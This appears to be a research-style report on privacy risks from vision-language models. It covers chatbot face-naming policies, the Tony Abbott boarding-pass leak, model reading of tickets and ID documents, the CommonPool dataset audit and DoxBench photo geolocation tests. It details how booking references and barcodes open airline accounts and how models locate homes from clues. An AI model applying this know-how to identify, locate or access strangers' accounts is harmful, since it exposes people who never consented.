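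Before releasing GPT-4's image features in 2023, OpenAI tested whether the model could identify celebrities, politicians, semi-private people and private people, and made it refuse most requests about sensitive traits. According to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*, the company said at the time that it was not ready to offer face recognition to the public, partly because some places require consent to use biometric data. Illinois has such a law, which covers face scans.

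OpenAI's more recent statements are broader. In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI promises to safeguard "individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI". Read literally, this protects the person who is chatting more clearly than the stranger in the uploaded photo, who is not interacting with the AI. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document on 29 October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. These two values conflict when a user asks the model to name a stranger, because the user's intent is clear but the possible harm falls on somebody else. The model has to weigh them itself, because general values do not decide the case in advance as Anthropic's rule does.

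Google's chatbot and its visual search tool have treated photos of people differently. In 2023 the chatbot Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, would not comment on images of people, known or unknown, and deleted the upload. The Decoder noted that Google Lens, the search tool, meanwhile recognised a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The PRISM results suggest that by the time of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google's chat models described people much more readily, but the results don't cover whether the models named them.

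### Whether chatbots should refuse

If a chatbot supplied names on request, a stalker would not need the face search that I-XRAY depended on. The person in the photo has usually not agreed to be identified and may never find out. The chatbot cannot tell whether the user is an old classmate or a violent former partner. Wrong names add to the harm, as they do in face search.

A chatbot that refuses to name anyone in a photo also withholds harmless information, such as the name of a president in a news photo. The refusal makes it harder for people to check whether a viral picture shows the politician it is said to show. Applied literally, the rule could even stop the chatbot from repeating the caption under a portrait.

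Blind people lose the most when chatbots refuse to say who is in a photo. A sighted wedding guest can see who is in the photos going around the table, but a blind guest has to ask, and if a chatbot refuses to answer, she has to rely on whoever is sitting next to her. Meta made a similar argument for NameTag. Letting chatbots name celebrities would not help her much, because the people she most wants to recognise are friends and relatives, and a model can rarely recognise private people from its training. She would need a way to store the faces of people who have agreed to it, which a rule against naming strangers could still allow.

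Refusing to describe people also deprives blind users of information. To build a training set without biometric traits, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite image descriptions, so that "a young Asian man" reading a book became "a person" reading one. In a sample of 500 descriptions, GPT-4o correctly removed the traits from 132 of the 146 that contained them and wrongly flagged 28 others. A model trained on the rewritten descriptions did about as well as before on general tests without people in them. Those tests don't measure what a blind user loses when every wedding guest is described as "a person", while sighted guests can see their friends' ages and faces.

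Mistakes are also riskier for a blind user. According to OpenAI, beta testers of GPT-4's image features worried that the model made basic errors, sometimes in a misleadingly matter-of-fact tone. A sighted user can often see that a name doesn't match a face, but a blind user may have no way to check and may mistake a stranger for her cousin.

An exception for public figures would work for heads of state and film stars, but it is harder to apply to people like those in the medium group of PII-VisBench. A regional celebrity has chosen some publicity, while an academic may have only a staff page and a few recorded talks. Others become widely known against their will, for example as victims of a crime or through an embarrassing video. A model that names everyone it recognises would name them too, because its ability to recognise someone depends on how often their face appeared with their name,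 not on whether they sought attention.

How much a refusal protects someone depends on what else the product can do. A chatbot that relies only on its training can seldom name a private person correctly, so its refusal mainly prevents wrong names. If the chatbot can also run an image search, the refusal may be the only thing that stops a user from learning a stranger's name from her photo. If she is wearing a name badge, a rule that covers only faces does not protect her, because it still lets the chatbot read the badge.

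## Tony Abbott's boarding pass and the reading of tickets and documents

A photo of a travel document can give a stranger access to the traveller's account. In March 2020 Tony Abbott, a former prime minister of Australia, flew from Tokyo to Sydney with Qantas and thanked the crew in an Instagram post. His photo showed his boarding pass and the receipt for his checked luggage. He had masked his frequent-flyer details, as Chris C. (2020) reported in *Former PM's private details exposed after sharing baggage tag online*. But the six-character booking reference was readable on the receipt, and the barcode on the pass was visible.

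### From the photo to the passport number

A friend sent the photo to Alex Hope, who organised a security conference, and asked, "can you hack this man?" Qantas's website required only the booking reference and the passenger's surname. Hope entered both and could see Abbott's flight times and frequent-flyer number, according to iTnews' *Researcher finds Tony Abbott's passport number in ticketing engine code*. Masking the frequent-flyer details in the photo had therefore not kept the number private.

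The more serious leak was in the page's HTML, the code a browser uses to build what the user sees. It contained Abbott's passport number and expiry date, his date of birth, his phone number and comments by Qantas staff. The page didn't display these details, but the website sent them to the browser of anyone who opened the booking. Hope said in SBS's *'What have I done'* that the whole process took less than an hour.

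Reporting the leak and getting it fixed took about six months. Hope emailed the Australian Signals Directorate, the government agency responsible for cyber security, unsure whether the email amounted to a confession, according to ACS (2020). In *Finding Tony Abbott's passport number* (mangopdf, 2021), a conference talk given under an online name, Hope recalled "desperately struggling to contact the right person". Hope also told Qantas, which contacted Amadeus, the supplier of its booking software. Five months later Qantas replied that Amadeus had fixed the problem, but gave no details. Qantas thanked Hope for the report, according to Travel Weekly's *Hacker uses boarding pass to reveal Tony Abbott's personal details*. Abbott did not object to Hope publishing the story, and asked for a crash course in information security.

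Amadeus's repair made some of the private data harder to reach but left the login unchanged. Chris C. found that a surname and a booking reference still opened a booking on Qantas's website afterwards. Anyone who had both could see the passenger's email address, phone number and meal preferences, which may hint at religion, and could change or even cancel flights.

### A password printed on luggage

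Abbott's photo exposed his booking reference, which mattered so much only because the airline treated the reference as a password. The security researcher Karsten Nohl, quoted in KrebsOnSecurity (2017), made the same complaint about airlines in general, saying that they issue the code as a kind of temporary password and then print it on every luggage tag next to the passenger's surname.

Six letters and digits allow at most 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, combinations, so nobody would guess a particular booking reference by hand. But everyone who handles the bag can read it, and a passenger usually can't change it after a leak, as they could a password. Nohl and a colleague also showed that some travel sites did little to stop a program from trying one code after another with the same surname.

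Others had found the same weakness before Hope. With a British Airways boarding pass that a friend had posted on Instagram, Michal Špaček, another security researcher, could view and edit the friend's passport details and cancel future flights. KrebsOnSecurity had shown in 2015 that the technique worked for Lufthansa customers. In a 2016 demonstration described by The Express Tribune, a Virgin Australia passenger's posted pass was enough to open the booking on Delta's website, which showed the fare and the last four digits of the passenger's credit card. In 2019 the hacker Noam Rotem found another flaw in Amadeus's system, which affected 141 airlines, according to iTnews.

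### What the barcode holds

A boarding-pass barcode stores a short line of text. In the airlines' shared format, it includes the passenger's name, the booking reference, the airports, the flight number, the date and the seat. It may also include a frequent-flyer number. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2016) described the contents as "simple unencrypted strings of characters". An ordinary barcode reader can therefore read them without a password or access to the airline's computers.

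Covering the printed text may leave all of this readable in the barcode. In the 2016 demonstration, a passenger's details could be read from the barcode even when the name and flight number were hidden. The barcode can also contain more than the printed text. Qantas stopped printing frequent-flyer numbers on its passes in 2019, but James Cridland found his own in the barcode of a later pass. KrebsOnSecurity reported in 2017 that United Airlines printed only the last three characters of the number on its passes but put the whole number in the barcode. Even if Abbott had covered the reference on his baggage receipt, it could still have been read from the barcode beside it.

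Covering part of a barcode, for example with a thumb, may not stop a scanner from reading it either. *Learning Moderately Input-Sensitive Functions* (2025) explains how a QR code, one common type, combines its data with redundant information calculated from that data. A scanner uses the redundancy to restore what dirt or damage has destroyed, up to roughly 30% of the code at the highest of the four protection levels. Other barcodes on boarding passes use the same kind of correction.

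A barcode decoder measures which squares or bars are dark and corrects errors by calculation, so it almost always returns either the exact string or nothing. A VLM reads printed text by predicting likely characters from the image and its knowledge of language, so it can return a plausible string that is wrong. It is probably poor at decoding barcodes on its own, because decoding requires exact arithmetic, but a system that lets its model run code could pass the image to an ordinary decoder. A model's score on printed text is therefore weak evidence of whether a barcode is safe to post.

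### Searching many photos

Anyone with good eyesight could read the booking reference without a VLM, as Hope did, but somebody had to notice the photo first. In 2020 Instagram had more than 122,000 pictures under the hashtag for boarding passes, according to iTnews. A person would need about 340 hours to look at each for ten seconds. A program can send the pictures to a model in parallel and keep only those with a readable reference, although many won't have one.

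A model can also find documents that nobody has labelled with a hashtag. *What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that first skims every post in an account. A small VLM writes a short description of each image, lists visible objects and text, and tags anything that may be private. The skim is meant to miss little, and later steps check what it finds, because a train ticket, for instance, doesn't show where its owner lives. Peng and colleagues tested the system on 50 invented users with 1,569 images in total. Only 8% of the private details planted in these accounts were stated outright, as a document might state them. The others had to be inferred, often from several posts. The 8% figure reflects how the test was designed, so it isn't an estimate of what real people post.

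Some vision models can now read a page photographed at an angle almost as well as a scanned one. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) compares models on pages that were scanned, photographed at an angle, bent, or photographed from a screen. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.5 out of 100 on both scanned and angled pages. GPT-5.2 fell from 84.4 to 75.0, and Dolphin-1.5, a small model specialised for reading documents, fell from 83.4 to 28.2. Xiaomi's own model, which has only 0.8 billion parameters, scored 96.4 on scanned pages and 94.5 on angled ones. These scores also cover tables and formulas, so they are only a rough guide to how well the models read tickets.

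Small print is harder to read, but enlarging parts of the image helps here too. In Vohra and Xu's tests, nine enlarged tiles raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy on small details from 50.7% to 83.7%, a much larger gain than for the Claude and Gemini models.

### How accurately models extract personal text

Xiaomi also tested its model on 1,655 document photos and app screenshots. The model had to put the requested details into a structured record, and an answer counted only if it matched the correct one, ignoring minor differences in format. The table gives the percentage correct for three small models.

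| Material | Xiaomi-OCR-0 | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-0.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID cards | 84.2 | 58.4 | 1.0 |
| Passports | 81.0 | 73.0 | 22.0 |
| Bank cards | 79.8 | 76.8 | 11.1 |
| Driving licences | 79.6 | 59.2 | 57.1 |
| ID cards in chat screenshots | 77.8 | 34.3 | 0.0 |
| Flight details | 73.0 | 43.0 | 20.0 |
| Addresses | 45.9 | 45.3 | 42.4 |

Xiaomi built its model from a version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, so comparing the first and last columns shows how much specialised training can improve a model without making it bigger. But Xiaomi wrote the test itself and did not include the leading commercial models. The flight questions asked for flight numbers and cities, so they don't measure how well a model reads booking references.

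Addresses were the hardest for Xiaomi's model, but other models do much better when an address is on a parcel. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 500 postal labels with four fields each, and counted a field as wrong if even one character was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.7 out of 100, GPT-5 81.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 79.5. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, scored 83.8. Layout probably explains part of the difference, because a label has the address in a predictable place, whereas Xiaomi's screenshots included delivery addresses, restaurants and meeting places.

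A score of about 91 per field still leaves many labels with a mistake. If each of four fields is right 91% of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right in about 69% of labels (0.91⁴). The real share may be higher, because errors tend to cluster on the worst photos. But someone looking for a house may not need the right postcode if they have the right street and number.

On Sun and colleagues' more varied documents, no model extracted more than about 56% of private details exactly. Refusals explain little of this, since the models refused only 2.7% of extraction requests on average, compared with 11.2% of requests that involved a single step of reasoning about a person. So the protection chatbots may give faces mostly did not extend to bank cards or addresses in these tests.

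### Invented readings

Some wrong answers come from misreading the image and others from guessing. Ji and colleagues found one case in which a model read a tax amount of 2.32 as 4.32 and another in which a model took the wrong line for the address. In a third case, the model gave an address that appeared nowhere in the picture.

A model's knowledge of language can make it read the word it expects instead of what is printed. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) changed "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL" and "PULL" to "PULLa" on signs, and models still read the original words. Layers that attended less to the text area were more likely to favour the wrong reading. A model could misread an unusual surname for the same reason. A booking reference rarely resembles a word, so the model is less likely to replace it with a familiar one, but it also has no context to help it identify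 an unclear character.

Newer work suggests that traditional OCR software reproduces text more faithfully than VLMs do. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) altered characters in printed Ancient Greek and Arabic texts. All five VLMs they tested deviated more from the displayed text than either of the two traditional systems. A modern boarding pass is easier to read, so the gap may not be the same size.

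Models also tend to guess at partly hidden text. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested them on ID cards, receipts and other documents with parts blurred or covered, and gave them credit for leaving out characters that nobody could read. GPT-4o scored 30.2 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35.0. A 7-billion-parameter model that He and colleagues had trained to recognise unreadable characters scored 58.1. The commercial models are now old, and current ones are more cautious in at least one setting. When Vohra and Xu printed random codes at less than half the size a model could read, all seven models failed to read any code correctly, and they rarely claimed to have read one.

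The consequences of a misreading depend on the kind of text. If a model gets one character of a booking reference wrong, the airline's website will almost certainly reject it, so the passenger is safe for the moment. There is no similar check to catch a wrong address.

### Better logins or more careful posting

Qantas told Hope that it advises customers not to post boarding passes, or at least to hide the key personal information. Abbott did try to hide something, but it was the wrong thing. The advice works only if people know that a harmless-looking code gives access to their booking and that the barcode contains that code too. It also doesn't help a passenger whose suitcase tag appears in somebody else's photo.

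Software could help people check a picture before they post it. *Vision Language Model Helps Private Information De-Identification in Vision Data* (2026) describes a VLM trained to find private text, such as phone numbers, so that software can mask it. Examples in the prompt helped more with passport numbers than with phone numbers, because the training data contained nothing like a passport number. The model could also miss text in poor-quality images, a serious limit because a stronger model may later read that text. A solid cover is safer than pixelation, because software can sometimes recover pixelated text.

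An airline can protect all its passengers by asking for something that is not on the ticket. United did this for password resets on frequent-flyer accounts. Until 2017, according to KrebsOnSecurity, someone who knew a customer's surname and account number could reset the password by guessing the answers to two multiple-choice questions. United then began requiring the customer to click a link in an email as well. A similar step for bookings would make even a correctly read booking reference useless on its own, whether a person or a model had read it. It would also inconvenience travellers who have lost access to their email or whose trip somebody else booked. An airline could reduce this inconvenience by showing flight times after the simple login and requiring the extra step only before it reveals contact details or allows a cancellation.

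The case for changing the login is stronger now that models can search so many photos, because even a small share of careless posts can expose many documents. But a better login protects only documents whose printed details let someone into an account. A photo of a passport or bank card shows the sensitive number itself, and copies can end up in the data that developers use to train models. For these documents, keeping the picture offline matters more than anything an airline can do. It also helps with boarding passes, which show strangers when their owners will be away from home even if the login is secure.

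## Passports, résumés and faces in the CommonPool training set

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) searched part of DataComp CommonPool, a public training set of 12.8 billion captioned images. They found passports, payment cards, résumés and a great many unblurred faces.

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) built CommonPool, described in *DATACOMP*, for research on choosing good training data. They collected image addresses from 2014 to 2022 snapshots of Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of the web. For captions they used alt text, the descriptions that websites attach to images for people who cannot see them. They downloaded about 16.8 billion images, removed sexually explicit and otherwise unsafe material and near-copies of test images, and drew 12.8 billion at random from the rest. They published the web addresses and captions but not the images,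 which users can download from the original websites with a script.

By the time of the audit, the DataComp datasets had 2.2 million downloads. That figure includes smaller subsets, so far fewer people may hold the full collection. Developers rarely disclose their training data, and it is unclear whether any popular commercial model used CommonPool. But CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, a similar collection used in training the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Imagen.

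### How the audit sampled and searched

Hong and colleagues used the official small version of CommonPool, a random sample of 12.8 million image-caption pairs. The full set is a thousand times larger, so each item they found represents about a thousand in it. When they downloaded the sample in April 2025, 21.4% of the links no longer worked, so they could search all the captions but only about 10 million of the pictures.

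To search the text inside the pictures, the researchers tested four free OCR programs on 100 images from the set and chose the best, which still recovered only 68% of the words. They then ran Presidio, Microsoft's tool for detecting personal details, over the captions and the extracted text. Presidio flagged 3.3 million names in the pictures' text alone, but many of its detections were wrong, and it often labeled random digits as account numbers. The researchers therefore used Presidio and keyword searches only to find candidates, which they inspected by eye before counting.

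They also sorted web addresses by type of website, looked up when an archive had first recorded them, and examined the image files' metadata. They ran a second face detector and compared its results with those supplied with CommonPool.

The counts are minimums because manual checks remove false alarms but cannot recover what the software missed, and the text search concentrated on English. *Privacy in Image Datasets*, a 2026 audit of the older LAION-400M collection, avoided some of these misses by looking for one kind of picture, pregnancy ultrasounds. Its researchers enlarged and rotated the ultrasounds before using OCR to look for names, places, dates and phone numbers.

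### Identity documents and résumés

The CommonPool sample contained credit cards with full names and security codes, US driving licences, social security numbers, and passports from various countries. It also contained birth certificates, mostly of celebrities. Hong and colleagues give no total for these documents. A few other pictures showed fake documents, with captions about generating or buying card and social security numbers.

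To estimate the number of résumés, the researchers searched the text in the pictures and found 3,634 downloadable images. Of these, 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that was not clearly fake. The researchers then looked for each person online and kept the 168 documents for which a public profile or news article matched the name and at least three other details, such as a job title, city or graduation year.

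Multiplying the 168 résumés by 1,000 gives an estimate of 168,000 résumé images in the full set. Allowing for chance in the sampling, Hong and colleagues put the number between 136,000 and 200,000. Their headline figure, "at least 136,000", is the bottom of that range. The range leaves out résumés that the search missed and those of people without a public profile. Scaling up all 805 documents would give about 805,000, though some of those may be convincing fakes. But the estimate counts images rather than people, and 20 of the 168 résumés had duplicates on image-hosting sites.

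Most of the 168 résumés showed a phone number, an email address and a physical address. Some also gave a date of birth, religion, disability, criminal record or passport number. A few included other people's details, either a referee's contact information or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

The pictures in CommonPool were already on the open web, but anyone who holds the dataset can search all the captions at once. The purpose has also changed, since many of these people posted a résumé to find work, probably before popular generative AI existed, and could hardly have agreed to its use in training.

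### Names and positions in metadata

About 102,000 images in the sample had a GPS entry in their metadata. The download script had garbled these entries, so Hong and colleagues extracted them again for 5,000 of the images. Of those, 28.6% had an exact latitude and longitude, and about 6% of the images with exact positions also had someone's full name in the metadata.

If those 5,000 images are typical, the full set has about 29 million images with exact locations, and roughly 1.7 million of those also include a name. The names came from fields for the camera's owner or the artist, so they probably belong to the photographer more often than to anyone in the picture. A photo taken at home could still link a name to a house.

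This risk comes mainly from people who hold the dataset, not from models trained on it. Gadre and colleagues trained their models on pictures and captions, without using the GPS position.

### Faces that the detector missed

CommonPool's download script blurs faces by default, but only where a face detector called SCRFD has already drawn a box. If SCRFD missed a face, the script leaves it as it was. A stronger blur makes no difference, because the script never applies it there. (How well a blur hides a face that it does cover is a separate question.)

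Small faces are easy to miss. To save computing power, Gadre and colleagues gave SCRFD copies of the images measuring 224 by 224 pixels, although the stored images were up to 512 pixels on the longer side. A face 20 pixels wide in a 512-pixel image would be about 9 pixels wide in the detector's copy. Most of the missed faces in the audit were smaller than 400 square pixels (20 by 20), and they were darker on average than the faces SCRFD found. A face that small is hard to identify, but the image's web address may lead to a larger original, and the audit also found many high-quality faces that SCRFD had missed.

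Before release, Gadre and colleagues tested SCRFD on 3,293 random images. Its recall, the share of images with faces in which it found every clearly visible face, was 90.5%. From their other scores one can work out that about 16% of the test images contained faces. On the full dataset this gives

12.8 billion × 0.16 × 0.095 ≈ 195 million

images with at least one missed face. Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition, had a recall of 93.75% in the same test and would still have left about 128 million. Even a detector with 99% recall would leave about 20 million.

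The 195 million is a rough figure because it rests on only about 50 images in which SCRFD missed a face. In a larger test from the audit, Hong and colleagues ran Rekognition on 100,000 random images, and it detected a face in 1,445 where SCRFD had detected none. They looked at each of these and found real human faces in 854, drawings in 357, and no face in 234. SCRFD had therefore missed every face in 0.854% of the sample, which scales to about 109 million images in the full dataset, with a range of 100 to 119 million.

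The audit's estimate is lower partly because it leaves out images in which SCRFD found some faces but missed others. It also leaves out faces that Rekognition missed. "At least 100 million" is therefore a cautious estimate of the number of images with unblurred faces.

In 52 of the 854 images, a name appeared in the caption or the picture. That suggests the full set has about 6.7 million images with both an unblurred face and a name, although with so few examples the true number could easily be a quarter higher or lower. The name may not always belong to the face, but where it does, a face search engine could use the pair to identify a stranger.

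### Precautions and warnings

In the documentation for CommonPool, Gadre and colleagues warned that the face detection used for blurring "could fail" and that people might still be identifiable. They considered it "highly likely" that the dataset contained sensitive data. They said the dataset was for academic research and called it "incredibly irresponsible" to build widely used products on it, but their licence for the table allows commercial use.

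CommonPool's makers used filters for unsafe content that removed about 19% of the downloaded pairs, but these screened for sexual, obscene or threatening material, so a passport would pass. According to Hong and colleagues, the makers did not run tools to remove email addresses or social security numbers. Judging by Presidio's errors, such tools would have missed some, but they could have reduced the number left in the dataset.

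More thorough face blurring would probably have reduced model quality only slightly. In one comparison, blurring lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, from 28.7% to 28.2%, and in another from 20.9% to 19.6%. Gadre and colleagues note that blurring a few areas unnecessarily doesn't harm privacy, which supports using a more sensitive detector. But running one at higher resolution on billions of images would have required more computing power.

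The blurring is also optional, and a user who turns it off still has the boxes that mark where the faces are. Even when a face is well blurred, the caption may include the person's name.

### From a dataset to a model's answer

The audit shows only that these details are in the dataset, not that a trained model has memorised them or would reveal them to a user. Hong and colleagues say that a detail's presence in the dataset doesn't guarantee that anyone can extract it from a model.

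A model may never be trained on a given picture in CommonPool. Gadre and colleagues intended the collection as a pool to select from, and their best training set, DataComp-1B, kept only 1.4 billion of the 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Their models also received pictures at 224 by 224 pixels. At that size, a résumé with 50 lines of text has fewer than five pixels per line, including the gap between lines, so a model could hardly learn a phone number from it. A model trained on larger images might, and a name in the caption is readable at any image size.

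These were CLIP-type models, which score how well a picture and a text match. They don't generate text, so they can't output a passport number, but they may learn to associate a name with a face. *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* (2026) describes a test for whether a name was in such a model's training data. The tester enters only the name, because adding a photo would expose the person's face to a model the tester may not trust. A positive result is evidence that the name was in the training data and affected the model, but it doesn't show that a user could get the person's address.

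Some models disclose training data. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers gave Stable Diffusion and Imagen captions from the training data and got back images almost identical to the originals. Other researchers extracted personal details that ChatGPT had memorised. Neither result shows how often this would happen with the documents in CommonPool. The PII-VisBench results suggest that it may be rare for obscure people.

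Someone with a copy of the dataset can open a picture of a passport and read it without using a model.

### What deletion can reach

CommonPool consists of links, so removing a photo from its original website stops later users from downloading it there. Links often stop working this way. Of those that failed in April 2025, 35.4% were broken or dead and 19.0% refused access. But the photo's caption and address remain in the table, and a copy on another website has its own address. Hong and colleagues traced one document with a social security number to a social media account in the person's name, but CommonPool linked to a copy on an image-hosting site. Deleting the original post would not have removed that copy.

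Gadre and colleagues accept requests to remove entries, although they had no plans to update CommonPool for scientific reasons. A removal affects only later downloads. Anyone who already has the table keeps the old entry, and anyone who has run the script may have the picture too. Nobody keeps a list of these people, so a person who wanted every copy deleted would not know whom to ask. LAION-5B has the same problem. Its makers withdrew it in December 2023, after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. They released a cleaned version in August 2024 but could not clean the copies others had already downloaded.

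Deleting a file does not change a model already trained on it, because training has already adjusted the model's internal numbers, a little for each batch of examples. To remove a picture's influence, a developer can retrain the model without it or try machine unlearning, which aims for the same result without starting again. Hong and colleagues advise caution with such repairs, because further training can make it easier to extract what a model has memorised. A developer can also block certain answers, which may prevent disclosure but leaves the memorised detail in the model.

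All of this assumes that people know their pictures are in CommonPool, but its makers notified nobody. When one woman found her medical photos in LAION-5B, one of that dataset's makers told her that the website hosting them was responsible, since LAION stored no images itself.

Website owners can object on behalf of many people at once through robots.txt, a file that lists what automated programs may fetch. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) cites earlier research showing that websites increasingly restrict the use of their data for AI training. CommonPool's snapshots end in 2022, before many of these restrictions were added. Gadre and colleagues write that they respect robots.txt, but Hong and colleagues found that the download script did not check the current file and followed only restrictions attached to individual images. The script may therefore still fetch pictures from a website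 that has since closed its whole photo archive to automated programs.

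## Finding where a photo was taken: tests on streets and homes

The exact locations in CommonPool's metadata came from GPS, but a VLM can also estimate a location from the picture alone. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models do this with casual photos, including selfies and pictures of homes. Doxing means publishing someone's private details, such as a home address, without their consent. The models tested are now old, so their 2025 scores probably understate today's risk.

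### The DoxBench photos

Most earlier tests used landmarks, tourist sights or street scenes with obvious clues. Luo and colleagues wanted pictures like the ones people share, so they built a collection called DoxBench from 500 photos they took with iPhones in and around six Californian cities, from Sacramento to San Diego. They posed for selfies and portraits, and deliberately included house numbers or licence plates in some pictures.

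The photos fall into three levels of risk. Level 1 photos, such as a selfie in a café, have one identifiable person as the main subject and don't show a home. Level 2 photos show a home, or the area right beside it, without an identifiable person. Level 3 photos show both. Luo and colleagues rank homes above selfies because a selfie reveals where someone was at one moment, while a home address stays useful to a stalker for years. The father's kitchen photo would be at level 3, but DoxBench probably has few pictures like it because the researchers worked in public or semi-public places, where porches and front yards are easier to photograph than kitchens.

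A separate "mirror" group contains photos with clues in reflections, such as those on a car body or in a window. The group recreates a case from Japan in which a stalker found a singer's address from a reflection in her eyes.

The researchers gave the photos to 13 models, including seven reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Each model received a short question about the location and had to reply with an address. The researchers converted the address into coordinates and measured the distance to the position the phone had recorded. For comparison, they recruited 268 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They could search the web but had less than six months' experience locating photos.

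An answer counted as precise if it was within 564 metres (1,850 feet) of the true position. California's privacy law uses that radius to define "precise geolocation", which it treats as sensitive personal information.

### Models against people

The table shows some results when each model gave one address per photo. The errors cover only the photos a model answered, while the last column covers all photos.

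| | Photos answered | Median error | Mean error | Within 564 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99% | 37.2 km | 140.1 km | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 14.8 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 11.3 km | 17.4% |
| o3 | 81% | 5.5 km | 13.6 km | 14.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 30.9 km | 166.6 km | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 2.0 km | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 (reasoning) | 16% | 3.4 km | 108.5 km | 4.9% |

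GPT-4o had by far the smallest errors, but it answered for only about one photo in eight, presumably the easiest ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered for most of the photos and was still three times as likely as the people to be within 564 metres. When the models could give three addresses per photo, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reached 22%.

Luo and colleagues conclude that most of the models outperformed non-experts. That is true of the 564-metre test, where eight of the 13 did better than the people, although GPT-4o was ahead by only 0.02 percentage points. On the researchers' own combined measure, GLARE, only four did better when giving one address. GLARE estimates how much the answers narrow down the photographer's position:

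GLARE = 100 × [H(v) + v × log₂(A / (π × d₁ × d₂))]

Here v is the share of photos answered, A is the Earth's land area, and d₁ and d₂ are the median and mean errors. The logarithm is the number of times the land area must be halved to reach the size of the typical error area. H(v) adds at most one bit for the information in whether the model answers at all. For GPT-5, the error area is π × 4.35 × 11.26, or about 154 square kilometres, which takes roughly 20 halvings to reach. Multiplying that number by the 78% of photos answered and adding 0.75 for H(v) gives 16.3 bits, or a GLARE of 1,634, compared with 1,310 for the people.

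GPT-4o scored only 390 because GLARE multiplies accuracy by the share of photos answered. This method is reasonable for comparing how much models reveal overall, but it understates the risk to someone whose photo GPT-4o did answer.

The human baseline is also low, because people doing small tasks for pay have little reason to spend an evening on one picture. A stalker may spend weeks on it and already know where the victim works. The comparison shows that models help a casually curious person find a location, but not that they outperform a determined one.

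The most sensitive photos were the hardest to locate. With one address per photo, the share located within 564 metres fell by 11.1 percentage points from level 1 to level 2 and by another 2.8 points from level 2 to level 3. The share in the mirror group was 3.5%. Luo and colleagues take the steady fall as evidence that their levels are sound, but a sensitive photo can be easy to locate if, for example, it shows a house number. Because of the fall, the overall scores make homes look easier to find than they were.

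### Which clues the models used

To learn how the models reached their answers, Luo and colleagues examined 596 cases in which o3, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had found the right metropolitan area for a level 2 or level 3 photo. They used another model, o4-mini, to sort the clues mentioned in the reasoning into categories, and ended up with 102.

The ten most common categories of clue included regional visual styles, architecture, vegetation, lighting, licence plate patterns, the text on street signs and traffic notices, and "waste management infrastructure", such as rubbish bins. Plants and light suggest a climate, a licence plate suggests a state, and a bin may suggest a town if the local council or contractor uses its own colours. A street sign can identify the street. Most of these clues are quasi-identifiers, and a model can combine several that a person would hardly notice, even when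 checking a photo for house numbers before posting it.

The models were also more accurate when they described the clues before giving an address. Among photos that four models had already answered, describing the clues first raised the share of answers within 564 metres of the true location by an average of 4.9 percentage points.

The list of clues is a limited explanation of how the models located photos. It comes from the models' written reasoning, which may leave out what actually determined their answers. Luo and colleagues also looked only at successful cases, so they could not tell whether the same clues led to wrong answers just as often. They counted a case as successful if the model found the right metropolitan area, so the list better explains how a model recognises Los Angeles than how it finds a particular house.

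### Country, city, street and address

A claim that a model can locate photos means little unless we know how close its guesses are to the true location. In *GeoCloak*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied photo edits that mislead models and, for comparison, tested eight models on unedited DoxBench photos. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Country | State | City | Street |
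|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9 | 91.4 | 44.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 91.3 | 32.2 | 13.5 |
| o3 | 97.7 | 72.4 | 28.6 | 13.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 89.1 | 75.9 | 21.1 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 30.5 | 14.9 | 2.8 |

GPT-5 almost always identified the right country but usually got the street wrong. Xu and colleagues, citing Luo and colleagues, write that such attacks have reached success rates of up to 99%, but in Xu and colleagues' own results only the country scores come close to that. Even those scores are less impressive than they look, because nearly all DoxBench photos come from California. A program that always answered "California, USA" would get almost everything in the first two columns right. However, Luo and colleagues added 50 Street View images from other states to check that their findings held elsewhere.

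Scoring answers by city name can also understate how close they are. In Luo and colleagues' test, half of GPT-5's answers were within 4.4 kilometres of the right place, but in the table it names the right city only a third of the time. This may be partly because greater Los Angeles consists of dozens of separate cities, so an answer can be close and still name the wrong one.

Many researchers therefore use distances, counting an answer within 25 kilometres as the right city and one within 1 kilometre as the right street. A circle with a 25-kilometre radius covers about 1,960 square kilometres, and one with a 1-kilometre radius covers 3.1. California's 564-metre radius gives almost exactly one square kilometre. In a neighbourhood with 5,000 residents per square kilometre, a "precise" answer still leaves about 5,000 possible people. Finding one household would require an answer within a few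 metres, which none of these scores measures. But someone who already knows the person's car or front door may not need an exact address.

Photos of landmarks hide the difference between identifying a country and identifying a street. A model that recognises a famous tower can recall its name, city and coordinates together. On an ordinary street, it may recognise the country from the road markings but have no clue to which street it is. A test with many landmarks therefore overstates how well the model can locate a photo taken outside someone's home.

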